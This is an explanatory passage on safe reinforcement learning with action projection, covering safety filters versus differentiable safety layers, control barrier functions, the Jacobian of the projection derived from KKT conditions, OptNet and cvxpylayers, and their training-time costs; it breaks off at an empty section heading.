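# How projecting actions onto a safe set changes what a reinforcement learning policy learns

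## Safety layers and the policies they correct

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An algorithm tries actions on a system, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the controller to earn higher rewards. In continuous control, the actions are vectors of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints or the pumping rates in a cooling plant, and some of them can wreck the machine. A common protection is a safety filter, which checks each action before it reaches the system and alters only the unsafe ones. Very often the filter is a projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest action in a set of safe ones.

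If its constraints are right, the filter keeps the system safe whatever the controller proposes, even when the controller's output is nearly random at the start of training. But the filter also changes what the controller learns from. When it replaces an action, the resulting reward is for an action the controller did not choose. In some training set-ups, the learning signal must also pass back through the replacement step to reach the controller's parameters. For years, engineers relied mainly on experiments to justify using such filters. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) found no theoretical comparison of the two usual set-ups, so they developed one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

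### Policies, critics and two gradients

At every time step the system is in some state $x$, a list of measurements such as positions and speeds. The policy is the controller's decision rule: a function $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network with weights $\theta$, that maps the state to an action $u$. The system then moves to a new state $x'$ and yields a reward $r$. The return adds up the rewards from a given moment on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the distant ones:

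$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Training looks for the weights with the highest expected return, $J(\theta)$.

The obvious method is to climb the gradient of $J$. The algorithm has no formula for the rewards or the dynamics, so it must estimate that gradient from recorded transitions $(x, u, r, x')$. Many methods do this using a second learned function, the critic. An action critic $q(x,u)$ estimates the return after taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following the policy from then on. A state critic $v(x)$ estimates the return from following the policy from $x$. The algorithm trains the action critic by regression, moving $q(x,u)$ towards the target $r + \gamma q(x',u')$ for each recorded transition, where $u'$ is the policy's action in $x'$. The difference $q(x,u) - v(x)$, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual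 behaviour in that state.

A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. Its gradient is a chain rule with two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\; \nabla_u q(x,u)\big|_{u=\pi_\theta(x)}\right]$$

The critic's slope $\nabla_u q$ gives the direction in which to change the action to raise the return, and the policy's slope $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ converts that direction into a change of weights. If the critic's slope is (2, 1), for example, the update pushes up both components of the action, the first twice as hard as the second. The update uses nothing else from the critic, so if the slope is zero in some direction, the policy does not move that way, even if actions further along are better. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm used in several experiments described below, updates its policy this way.

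A random policy defines a probability density $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ and draws its action from it. Here an algorithm can estimate the gradient without differentiating the critic at all:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi(x,u)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\right]$$

The number $\Psi$, often the advantage, measures how good the sampled action $u$ was. The other factor, called the score, is the direction in weight space that makes this action more likely. The update therefore makes actions that turned out better than usual more probable. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score with respect to the mean is $(u-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so the update moves the mean towards a good action and away from a bad one.

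### Safe now and safe later

Deciding which actions are safe is hard because an action can satisfy the constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car is 4 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The action is the acceleration over the next second, and the constraint is that the car must not touch the wall. Full acceleration satisfies the constraint for that second, since the car travels 2.5 metres and is still 1.5 metres from the wall. But it is now moving at 3 metres per second and needs 4.5 metres to brake, so it will hit the wall whatever action follows. Only an acceleration of zero or less leaves enough room to brake.

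Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, distinguish between being safe now and being able to stay safe. One set of inequalities describes whether the system is safe at this moment. Another, usually different, describes the safe set $S(x)$, which contains the actions in state $x$ after which the system can still stay safe at all future times. This set depends on the state, so it can include accelerating when a car is 40 metres from a wall but exclude it when the car is much closer.

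Computing the safe set exactly can be prohibitively difficult, as Gros and colleagues point out, and designers may then settle for a smaller convex set inside it. They give up some actions that would have been safe. In exchange they get a well-behaved projection, since a closed convex set has exactly one point closest to any given proposal. Write $u$ for the proposed action, the one the policy outputs, and $\tilde u$ for the executed action, the one the system receives. The projection $\Phi$ then solves

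$$\tilde u = \Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in S(x)$$

and leaves every proposal that already lies in $S(x)$ untouched.

### Where the constraint comes from

The idea of a safety layer goes back to *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to prevent any constraint violation, even during training, in plants such as datacentre cooling units. Shortly before, Pham and colleagues had put a full optimization solver inside a policy network, with constraints that experts wrote by hand for a robot arm. Dalal and colleagues wanted to learn the constraints from logged data instead, and to avoid needing the solver.

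Their method tracks a few safety signals, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, each of which has to stay below a limit $C$. (For a distance, which must stay above a limit, one flips the sign.) If $c(x)$ is the present value of a signal, a small neural network $g$ predicts its next value:

$$c(x') \approx c(x) + g(x)^\top u$$

The prediction is linear in the action, but its coefficients $g(x)$ can depend on the state in a complicated way. To fit it, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task before reinforcement learning began. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. They also found that holding one random action fixed for a whole episode made the network's predictions more accurate but the safety layer worse, so varied data mattered more than low prediction error.

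Linear constraints turn the projection into a quadratic program, the minimization of a quadratic function under linear inequalities. Solvers for those exist, but one further assumption makes them unnecessary. Call a constraint active if it holds with equality at the executed action. If at most one constraint is active at a time, the answer is a formula:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(x)^\top u + c(x) - C}{g(x)^\top g(x)}\right), \qquad \tilde u = u - \lambda\, g(x)$$

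The numerator is how far the proposal would overshoot the limit. Dividing by $g^\top g$ turns that overshoot into a step along $g$ just long enough to cancel it.

A two-dimensional action with the constraint $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$ makes a convenient running example; two motors on one power supply would give such a limit. Here $g = (1, 1)$ and $c - C = -1$. Let the policy propose (1, 1). The overshoot is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and $g^\top g = 2$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and

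$$\tilde u = (1, 1) - 0.5\,(1, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The correction, which is the proposed action minus the executed action, is also (0.5, 0.5), with a length of about 0.71. It is perpendicular, or normal, to the boundary line $u_1 + u_2 = 1$. A proposal of (0.3, 0.4) would have passed through unchanged.

With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues compute a $\lambda$ for each and apply only the largest. This can fail at a corner of the safe set, where more than one constraint is active. If the example also required $u_1 \le 0.2$, that constraint's $\lambda$ would be 0.8, larger than 0.5, so the formula would return (0.2, 1), whose sum of 1.2 breaks the original limit. The true projection is (0.2, 0.8). Corners caused no trouble in their tasks, where the constraints are distances to walls and one wall is normally the nearest. For other systems, they suggest a proper solver, a search over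 the possible combinations of active constraints, or a single learned signal that represents several constraints.

The linear model's more serious limitation is that it predicts only one step ahead and does not account for the car's braking distance. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by setting the limits slightly inside the true ones, so that the correction starts early. This is reasonable for the systems they had in mind, which respond within one or a few steps, but the width of the margin is a matter of judgement.

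Control theorists have a more principled device for building the future into a constraint on the present action. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is non-negative on the safe states and negative outside them, and the designer limits how fast it may fall. For a system whose motion is linear in the action, $\dot x = f(x) + B(x)u$, the condition reads

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + B(x)\,u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

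The left side is the rate of change of $h$. Well inside the safe region, $h$ is large and the state can approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary, $h = 0$, so $h cannot decrease further and the state cannot cross. (The general form replaces $\alpha h$ with an increasing function of $h$, and some methods learn its parameters together with the policy.) For a given state the inequality is linear in $u$, so a filter can again solve a quadratic program to find the closest action to the proposal that satisfies it.

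The rate of change of $h$ must depend on the action, or the inequality cannot limit it. For the car, the distance $d$ to the wall fails this requirement because its rate of change is minus the speed, whatever the acceleration. Distance minus braking distance, $h = d - v^2/2$, meets it. While the car rolls forward, the rate of change of this $h$ under acceleration $a$ is $-v - va$, and the inequality becomes $a \le \alpha h / v - 1$. At 4 metres and 2 metres per second, $h$ is 2, and $\alpha = 1$ gives $a \le 0$. When $h$ reaches zero, the only permitted action is full braking. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter brake earlier, so $\alpha = 0.5$ requires $a \le -0.5$ in the same state. A valid barrier function must also leave at least one available action in every safe state, which this one does because the brakes are always strong enough to satisfy the inequality.

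A control-invariant set does the same job using a set of states instead of a rate. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the next state inside it, and the safe actions are those that do so. For the car, one such set contains all states in which the braking distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. A robust control-invariant set keeps this property under every disturbance up to a stated size. Markgraf and colleagues computed robust sets for a pendulum and a quadrotor in their experiments.

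Predictive filters do more of their computation online. At each step, the filter uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions. It keeps the first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal, while requiring every predicted state to satisfy the constraints and the last state to lie in a region already certified as safe. The system executes the first action, and the filter plans again. The certified region can be much smaller than the set of states the filter allows, because the plan only has to reach that region by its last step. However, the filter must optimize over a whole trajectory at every step, and for nonlinear systems the resulting set of safe actions need not be convex.

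All these constructions give the policy a set $S(x)$ and a nearest point in it. The effect on learning depends far more on where in the training loop the projection occurs than on the choice of construction.

### Filter in the environment, layer in the policy

Suppose that in state $x$ the policy proposes (1, 1), the filter executes (0.5, 0.5), and the system returns a reward $r$ and a next state $x'$. The designer must then choose what the algorithm records for this step.

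When the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm records the transition with the proposed action, $(x, (1,1), r, x')$. It treats the filter as an unknown part of the system, like friction. The critic learns the value of *proposing* (1, 1) and has to learn the filter's effects from data. The policy update uses the critic's slope at (1, 1), just as it would without a filter. Markgraf and colleagues call this arrangement safe environment RL and say its main attraction is that the learning algorithm stays unchanged and keeps any theoretical guarantees it had.

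With a safety layer in the policy, the algorithm records $(x, (0.5,0.5), r, x')$. The policy now consists of the network and the projection together, and its output is the executed action. The critic learns the value of *executing* (0.5, 0.5) and never receives an unsafe action; even the next action in its regression target has to go through the projection first. For a deterministic policy the update starts from the critic's slope at the executed action and works backwards:

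$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\; \nabla_u \Phi(x,u)\; \nabla_{\tilde u}\, q(x,\tilde u)\right]$$

The new middle factor is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that shows how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. It includes the filter's effect directly in the policy gradient, so the critic does not have to learn that effect. With a stochastic policy, the algorithm can keep using the score function of the proposed action and does not need the Jacobian, but the critic must then evaluate the executed action.

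The backward pass through an optimization problem adds computing time. Markgraf and colleagues, who used a general-purpose software library for it, measured 3 to 12 times the computing time needed when the filter is part of the environment. The gap was largest where the projection problem was most complex. A closed formula like the one for a single active constraint avoids most of this extra computation.

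### What the early experiments tested

Dalal and colleagues do not say which arrangement they trained with. They make the correction the last layer of the policy network and stress that it is differentiable almost everywhere, which suggests that gradients went through it. But they also call the word "layer" a purely semantic choice and present the correction as a small calculation that can be attached to any continuous controller, learned or not. They never write out a policy update that includes the correction or specify whether the critic received proposed or executed actions. Markgraf and colleagues list the work among those that embed the projection to let gradients pass through it. That reading is plausible but unconfirmed, and the results below are weak evidence about gradients in particular.

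The tests used four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the policy set the velocity of a ball to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. The ball had to stay inside an interval of length 1 or a cube with sides of length 1, and the safety layer began correcting actions when the ball came within 0.1 of a wall. The two Spaceship tasks took place in a corridor and a diamond-shaped arena. There the policy controlled thrust, so inertia mattered, and it earned 1,000 points only on reaching the target. The safety margin in the Spaceship tasks was 0.05, and the corridor was 1 wide. In all four tasks, touching a wall ended the episode.

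Dalal and colleagues compared plain DDPG, DDPG with a penalty for coming near a wall, and DDPG with the safety layer, using ten random seeds for each. For the penalty method, they tried six widths for the penalized zone and kept the best one per task, but it still violated the constraints in a significant share of episodes. With the safety layer, they counted no violations in any evaluation episode, for any seed or task. The layer also raised the return. On the Ball tasks, it gave the best results and the fastest convergence. On the Spaceship tasks, DDPG with the layer was the only variant that converged.

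Probably little of that gain comes from better gradients. Without the layer, a ship that hits a wall goes back to the start without having received any reward. The layer lets it keep drifting until it happens to reach the target, which is also how Dalal and colleagues explain the gain. The Ball tasks also suit a projection, because the target always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, well inside the walls at 0 and 1. A policy that learns the task therefore has little reason to press against the constraint.

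Dalal and colleagues filmed several episodes during training in the corridor, colouring the spaceship red in proportion to the strength of the safety layer's correction. The red flashes became rarer as training progressed, and the researchers concluded that the policy was gradually learning the layer's evasive manoeuvres. They do not report the number of corrections or any test of the trained policy without the layer.

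The gradient certainly passed through the projection in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), because Chow, Nachum and colleagues built the projection into the policy network and trained the whole network end to end. They extended the safety layer, which they described as a tool for simple single-step constraints, to limit the expected total of some cost over a whole run. They used a Lyapunov function to break this long-run limit into a separate constraint for each state. After linearization, the projection has nearly the same closed form as in the original safety layer.

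*Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, a later version of this work by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, compares projecting actions with projecting the policy's weights. Action projection converged faster and with fewer violations on many of the simulated locomotion tasks, which they attribute to smoother gradient updates. So a gradient that passes through a projection can train a useful policy. Their notion of safety is looser, however. In a navigation task, the robot had a budget of collision energy that let it brush along a wall but not ram it, and every method they tried settled above the budget. Chow and colleagues state that errors in the learned functions leave the approach without a provable guarantee.

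These experiments show that policies can learn when their actions are projected, but they do not separate two questions about how this happens. In the running example, the proposals (0.8, 0.8), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all lead to the executed action (0.5, 0.5) and so to the same return. Suppose the critic's slope at that point is (2, 1), which favours increasing both components, especially the first. The first question is how much of this signal passes back through the projection to the weights of a policy that proposed (1, 1). The second is what the policy learns from the signal that gets through. It might learn to propose a good safe action itself, perhaps (1, 0), which is also on the boundary, or it might keep proposing (1, 1) indefinitely and rely on the projection for safety.

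## Differentiating through the projection

To pass the critic's gradient at (0.5, 0.5) back to a policy that proposed (1, 1), the algorithm needs the Jacobian of the projection. If only one constraint is active, the projection has a formula that the algorithm can differentiate directly. With several constraints, the executed action usually comes from an iterative solver, so there is no formula to differentiate.

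One way to differentiate through the projection is to unroll the solver. The software records every iteration and backpropagates through all of them, as if each were another layer of the network. Amos and Kolter (2017) point out in *OptNet* that this makes the network substantially larger, and that solvers for constrained problems often contain steps that are hard to unroll. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) add in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* that the derivative is only approximate and that programmers must tailor the method to each solver.

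Implicit differentiation avoids these problems by using only the equations that the solution satisfies. Suppose $z$ solves $z^3 + z = p$. At $p = 2$, the solution is $z = 1$. If $p$ changes by a small amount $dp$, the equation still holds only if $z$ changes by a $dz$ with $(3z^2 + 1)\,dz = dp$, so $dz/dp = 1/4$. This derivative is the same whether Newton's method or trial and error found $z = 1$. The implicit function theorem requires the factor multiplying $dz$, which becomes a matrix when there are several unknowns, to be invertible. With implicit differentiation, the memory needed for training doesn't grow with the number of solver iterations, as Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

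### The equations that the executed action satisfies

Describe the safe set by inequalities $s_i(x,a) \le 0$, where $a$ is a candidate action. The running example has one of them, $s(x,a) = a_1 + a_2 - 1$. The Lagrangian of the projection adds the constraints, each with a weight $\mu_i$, to the squared distance from the proposal:

$$\mathcal{L}(a,\mu) = \tfrac12 \lVert a - u \rVert^2 + \sum_i \mu_i\, s_i(x,a)$$

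The weights are called multipliers, and the solver finds them together with the action. At the solution, the executed action $\tilde u$ and the multipliers satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

$$\tilde u - u + \sum_i \mu_i \nabla_a s_i(x,\tilde u) = 0, \qquad s_i(x,\tilde u) \le 0, \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i\, s_i(x,\tilde u) = 0$$

The equation on the left sets the gradient of the Lagrangian to zero, which makes the correction $u - \tilde u$ a weighted sum of constraint gradients, which are vectors normal to the boundary. The last condition forces the multiplier of any inactive constraint to be zero, so only active constraints can contribute to the sum.

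In the running example, the constraint's gradient is (1, 1), so the left equation is $(0.5, 0.5) - (1, 1) + \mu\,(1, 1) = 0$. This gives $\mu = 0.5$, which equals $\lambda$ in Dalal and colleagues' formula.

### The Jacobian, step by step

Now change the proposal by a small $du$. The executed action moves by some $d\tilde u$ and the multipliers by some $d\mu$. If the change is small enough, constraints with positive multipliers stay active and constraints with room to spare remain irrelevant. The calculation therefore needs only the active constraints. Let the columns of a matrix $G$ be their gradients at $\tilde u$. Differentiating the left KKT equation and the equalities $s_i = 0$ of the active constraints gives two linear equations:

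$$H\, d\tilde u + G\, d\mu = du, \qquad G^\top d\tilde u = 0$$

$$H = I + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \mu_i \nabla_a^2 s_i(x,\tilde u)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the Lagrangian. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the squared distance, and the sum comes from the curvature of the active constraints.

By the second equation, $d\tilde u$ is perpendicular to every active gradient, so the executed action can only slide along the boundary. Let $N$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that remain. Then $G^\top N = 0$ and $N^\top N = I$, and the movement has the form $d\tilde u = N n$ for some vector $n$ still to be found. Putting this into the first equation and multiplying from the left by $N^\top$ removes the unknown multipliers, because $N^\top G = 0$:

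$$N^\top H N\, n = N^\top du$$

Solving for $n$ and multiplying by $N$ gives the result that Gros and colleagues prove:

$$d\tilde u = M\, du, \qquad M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$$

$M$ is the Jacobian of the projection. Because it is symmetric, the same matrix maps a small change in the proposed action to the change in the projected action, and maps the critic's gradient at the projected action back to the proposed action. In the policy gradient for a safety layer, $M$ is the middle factor, $\nabla_u \Phi$. Gros and colleagues warn that an algorithm that projects its actions but omits $M$ will generally follow a biased gradient.

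The proof assumes that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent and that $N^\top H N$ is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction along the boundary. Together, these assumptions make the system for $d\tilde u$ and $d\mu$ invertible, as the implicit function theorem requires.

For flat constraints, such as $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, the second derivatives are zero and $H = I$. Since $N^\top N = I$, the inverse in the middle disappears and

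$$M = N N^\top$$

In the running example, the only direction along the boundary is $N = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A small change to the proposal confirms this. If the policy proposes (1.1, 1) instead of (1, 1), the overshoot is 1.1 and the projection returns (0.55, 0.45). The proposal moved by (0.1, 0) and the executed action moved by (0.05, −0.05), which is 0.1 times the first column of $M$.

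A critic slope of (1, 0) therefore reaches the policy as (0.5, −0.5), so the update shifts effort from the second motor to the first. A slope of (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). The slope (2, 1) from the previous section also becomes (0.5, −0.5), since it differs from (1, 0) only by (1, 1). The proposals (0.8, 0.8) and (2, 2) yield the same $M$, so the distance from a flat boundary does not affect the gradient.

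There is an equivalent form that needs no $N$. For flat constraints, $NN^\top = I - G(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top$. With one active constraint whose gradient is $g$, a critic slope $v$ turns into

$$M v = v - \frac{g^\top v}{g^\top g}\; g$$

which simply subtracts the part of $v$ that points along $g$. Differentiating the closed formula of Dalal and colleagues, with $g$ held fixed, gives the same expression.

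The two extremes are $M = I$, when no constraint is active, and $M = 0$, when the active constraints leave the action no freedom. The second case occurs at the corner (0.2, 0.8) if the example also requires $a_1 \le 0.2$. For the proposal (1, 1), the multipliers are 0.2 for the sum constraint and 0.6 for the extra limit, so both constraints are firmly active and every critic slope becomes (0, 0).

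Anyone who programs the general formula should check its sign, because Markgraf and colleagues print it without the minus. If $F(\tilde u, \mu, u) = 0$ stands for the KKT equations, then by the theorem, the derivative of the unknowns $(\tilde u, \mu)$ with respect to $u$ is minus the inverse of the derivative of $F$ with respect to the unknowns, times the derivative of $F$ with respect to $u$. With no active constraint, their version would give $-I$ instead of $I$ and send the policy away from better actions. The error is presumably only in the write-up, since they computed the Jacobian with existing software in their experiments.

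### The derivative with respect to the limit

The same equations also show how the executed action responds when the constraint itself changes. Write a flat constraint as $g^\top a \le b$, where $b$ is the offset, and change $b$ by $db$ with the proposal held fixed. The equations become

$$d\tilde u + g\, d\mu = 0, \qquad g^\top d\tilde u = db$$

The first gives $d\tilde u = -g\,d\mu$. Substituting that into the second gives $d\mu = -db/(g^\top g)$, and hence

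$$\frac{d\tilde u}{db} = \frac{g}{g^\top g}$$

In the running example this is (0.5, 0.5). If the power supply could deliver 1.1 instead of 1, the projection of (1, 1) would be (0.55, 0.55).

This derivative is normal to the boundary, the direction that $M$ removes. A critic slope of (1, 1) gives the policy a gradient of zero, but it gives the offset a gradient of $1 \cdot 0.5 + 1 \cdot 0.5 = 1$. A method that trains constraint parameters can therefore use the part of the critic's signal that does not reach the proposal.

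For a control barrier function, the parameter might be $\alpha$, which sets how fast $h$ may fall. The car at 4 metres and 2 metres per second had the limit $a \le \alpha h/v - 1$ with $h = 2$. The derivative of this limit with respect to $\alpha$ is $h/v = 1$, so if the filter is limiting the car's acceleration and the critic's value estimate rises with acceleration, gradient ascent will raise $\alpha$. This is acceptable as long as the barrier condition remains valid for the new $\alpha$. If the parameter were the offset of a physical limit, gradient ascent would loosen the limit beyond what the machine can withstand.

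### OptNet and cvxpylayers

Amos and Kolter built these calculations into a neural network layer called OptNet, which solves a quadratic program whose coefficients can all depend on the previous layer. A projection onto flat constraints is the special case in which the network supplies the proposal and the designer supplies the constraints. Amos and Kolter originally wanted networks to learn the constraints from examples instead. In one experiment, a network with an OptNet layer learned most of the rules of 4×4 Sudoku within three passes through 9,000 training puzzles.

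The layer never computes $M$ as a separate matrix. Given the critic's slope $v$, it is enough to solve one linear system. With only the active constraints included, the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix} H & G \\ G^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p \\ \nu \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} v \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $p = Mv$ is the gradient for the proposal and $\nu$ holds the gradients for the offsets. In the running example, $v = (2, 1)$ gives $p = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $\nu = 1.5$.

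OptNet's solver uses an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the constraints and factorizes nearly the same matrix at every iteration. The backward pass reuses the last factorization, so Amos and Kolter say it adds virtually no computation. Most of the computation goes into solving the problem, which takes time that grows as the cube of the number of variables or constraints. They considered about 1,000 dimensions the practical limit. To keep training feasible, they wrote a solver that handles a whole batch of problems at once on a graphics processor. It solved a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi.

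OptNet requires users to put their problem into a fixed matrix form by hand. Agrawal and colleagues removed this requirement with cvxpylayers. The user writes the objective and constraints much as they would appear on paper, and the software converts them into a cone program, a standard form that covers a large class of convex problems. A solver then solves the cone program, and a final step extracts the variables the user wants from the solution. The conversion is a linear map that the software computes once and stores as a sparse matrix, so backpropagating through it only requires multiplying by the transpose. The derivative of the solver step comes from the optimality conditions, so any cone program solver can be used.

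This convenience depends on how parameters enter the problem. A parameter may multiply a variable, as in $g(x)^\top a$, but not another parameter. If a barrier constraint contains the term $\alpha h(x)$, and both $\alpha$ and $h(x)$ enter the layer as parameters, the user has to multiply them beforehand or introduce an extra variable.

Walter and colleagues used cvxpylayers to train policies in differentiable simulators, where the reward's gradient with respect to the executed action comes from the simulated physics as well as from a learned critic. Their chain rule again ends with the safeguard's Jacobian. They prove that when the safeguard projects onto a zonotope, a kind of symmetric polytope, this Jacobian lacks full rank at every unsafe proposed action where it exists and the active constraints have positive multipliers.

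### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a designer enters the limit $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ twice. The two gradients are then dependent, and the KKT conditions fix only the sum of the multipliers, 0.5, so the linear system has no unique solution. But the projection is unchanged, so $M = NN^\top$ is still correct. When Agrawal and colleagues' software cannot invert a system, it computes a least-squares solution, which they call a heuristic.

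In the small system above, the shortest such solution still gives the right gradient for the proposal. For the critic slope (1, 1), it assigns a gradient of 0.5 to each copy's offset. But tightening one copy has a derivative of 1, because that copy then binds alone, while loosening it has a derivative of 0, because the other copy still binds. The system for a cone program is larger, so cvxpylayers may divide the gradient differently. A filter with fixed limits never uses the offset gradients, but a method that learns the limits does.

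A different problem arises when a constraint is active but its multiplier is zero. This happens at the proposal (0.5, 0.5), which lies exactly on the boundary. A small move inwards passes through unchanged, whereas an outward move along the normal has no effect on the executed action. The projection therefore has a kink at this point, with Jacobian $I$ on the inner side and $NN^\top$ on the outer side. Kinks also occur outside the safe set. With the extra limit $a_1 \le 0.2$, the proposal (0.7, 1.3) projects to the corner (0.2, 0.8). Slightly reducing the proposal's first component moves the executed action off the corner, and the Jacobian jumps from 0 to $NN^\top$.

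Gros and colleagues disregard such states because they have probability zero. Amos and Kolter prove a related result for quadratic programs. If the objective is strictly convex and any equality constraints are independent, the solution has an ordinary Jacobian for all problem data except a set of measure zero. At the exceptional points, it has a Clarke generalized derivative, which is the set of limits of nearby Jacobians and all weighted averages of those limits. Walter and colleagues use any element of that set.

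These arguments are convincing for random proposals. They are weaker when training drives the policy towards the boundary, as some penalties on the correction do, because many proposals then lie within numerical error of a kink. An interior-point solver stops with a tiny positive multiplier $\mu$ and a tiny remaining distance $\sigma = b - g^\top \tilde u$ from the limit. Putting those values into OptNet's equations for one flat constraint gives

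$$M = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g + \sigma/\mu}$$

Near a kink, the computed derivative can be any blend of $I$ and $NN^\top$, depending on the ratio of two numbers close to zero. Each blend is a valid generalized derivative, but solvers with different tolerances may give noticeably different gradients.

On curved boundaries, $H$ can no longer be left out. Let the safe set be the disc $\lVert a \rVert^2 \le 1$ and the proposal (2, 0), which projects to (1, 0). The constraint's gradient there is (2, 0), so $\mu = 0.5$. Its matrix of second derivatives is $2I$, so $H = 2I$. The boundary runs in the direction $N = (0, 1)$, and

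$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The formula for a flat boundary, $NN^\top$, would give 1 instead of 0.5, doubling the gradient along the boundary. For the proposal (4, 0), the correct entry is 0.25. So on a convex curved boundary, a policy that proposes actions far outside the safe set gets a weaker gradient even in the directions where the gradient is not zero.

When the safe set is the region outside a disc, as it might be around an obstacle, the signal along the boundary grows instead of shrinking. A proposal at (0.5, 0) still projects to (1, 0), but now $H = 0.5\,I$ and the signal doubles. It grows without bound as the proposal approaches the centre. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally close, so the projection is not unique, $N^\top H N$ is zero and the second assumption fails. Convex constraints rule this out because their curvature can only add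 to the identity matrix in $H$.

Some predictive filters can add curvature through the objective, because they weigh closeness to the proposed action against a cost on the rest of the planned trajectory. Gros and colleagues treat the lowest achievable value of that cost as a function of the first action and add its second derivatives to $H$. If the cost depends on the policy's weights, the right-hand side of the equations also needs another term.

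If the safe set is empty, the projection does not exist and there is no KKT point to differentiate. Gros et al. and Markgraf et al. consider only states with at least one safe action, but a real system can reach a state with none if its model is wrong or a disturbance is larger than expected.

Engineers often guard against this with a slack variable $\xi$, which lets the filter exceed a limit at a price:

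$$\min_{a,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - u \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\, \xi^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top a \le b + \xi$$

The problem now always has a solution, and repeating the derivation gives

$$M = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g + 1/\rho}$$

This matrix has full rank. With $\rho = 10$ in the running example, the executed action is about (0.524, 0.524), which exceeds the limit by 0.048, or 4.8% of the original overshoot. The critic slope (1, 1) now reaches the policy as (0.048, 0.048), also 4.8% of its original size. The two percentages are always equal for a single constraint, so the filter can pass on more of the slope in the normal direction only by leaving an equal share of the overshoot uncorrected.

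With a linear penalty $\rho\,\xi$, where $\xi \ge 0$, the result depends on the size of $\rho$. If $\rho$ is larger than the multiplier of the strict problem, here 0.5, the slack stays at zero and the filter acts as it does in the strict problem. With $\rho = 0.3$, the executed action is (0.7, 0.7), which violates the limit by 0.4. $M$ is then the identity matrix, because the filter subtracts the same vector (0.3, 0.3) from every nearby proposal. A full gradient can therefore mean that the filter has stopped enforcing its constraint.

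### The cost in training time

Markgraf and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps of TD3, a refinement of DDPG, on a single processor. They compared TD3 using a safety layer built with cvxpylayers to TD3 with the filter as part of the environment. The ranges below cover the plain safety layer and two versions with additional training terms.

| Task | What the filter must verify | Training time (filter in environment = 1) |
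|---|---|---|
| Navigation around obstacles | The action lies in a given safe set | 3.55–3.71 |
| Pendulum | All possible next states lie in a safe set | 5.49–6.04 |
| Quadrotor | All possible next states lie in a safe set | 9.02–12.01 |
| Battery and heat pump in a building | All possible next states lie in a safe set | 12.25–12.51 |

Checking that one set lies inside another is much harder than checking that a single point does. Markgraf and colleagues represent both sets as zonotopes, each described by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. To certify that one zonotope contains the other, the solver must find a matrix with an entry for each pairing of an outer generator with an inner one, plus one more number for each outer generator. If the outer set had ten generators and the inner set had five, this would add 60 unknowns to a pendulum problem whose action is a single number.

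These ratios seem inconsistent with OptNet's backward pass, which adds very little computation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the extra time to computing the sensitivities with cvxpylayers, but part of it probably comes from additional forward solves. A filter in the environment solves one projection per step. With a safety layer, TD3 also has to project the next action in every regression target for the critic, and every proposal in the batch when it updates the policy. The timings do not separate the sensitivity computation from these additional solves. After training, both arrangements need only one forward projection per step.

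Markgraf and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce computation time. Designers can often split a large system into smaller safety problems and solve them in parallel, and newer differentiable layers may also be faster. They point to Pi-net, by Grontas and colleagues (ICLR 2026), which imposes hard constraints on neural networks with orthogonal projection layers, and to FSNet, Nguyen and Donti's feasibility-seeking network for constrained optimization. They also mention a method by Frey and colleagues (2025) for differentiating nonlinear model predictive control, a natural candidate for predictive filters with nonlinear models. They did not time any of the three, so any speedup for safety layers is still only expected.

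## Why the signal across the boundary disappears

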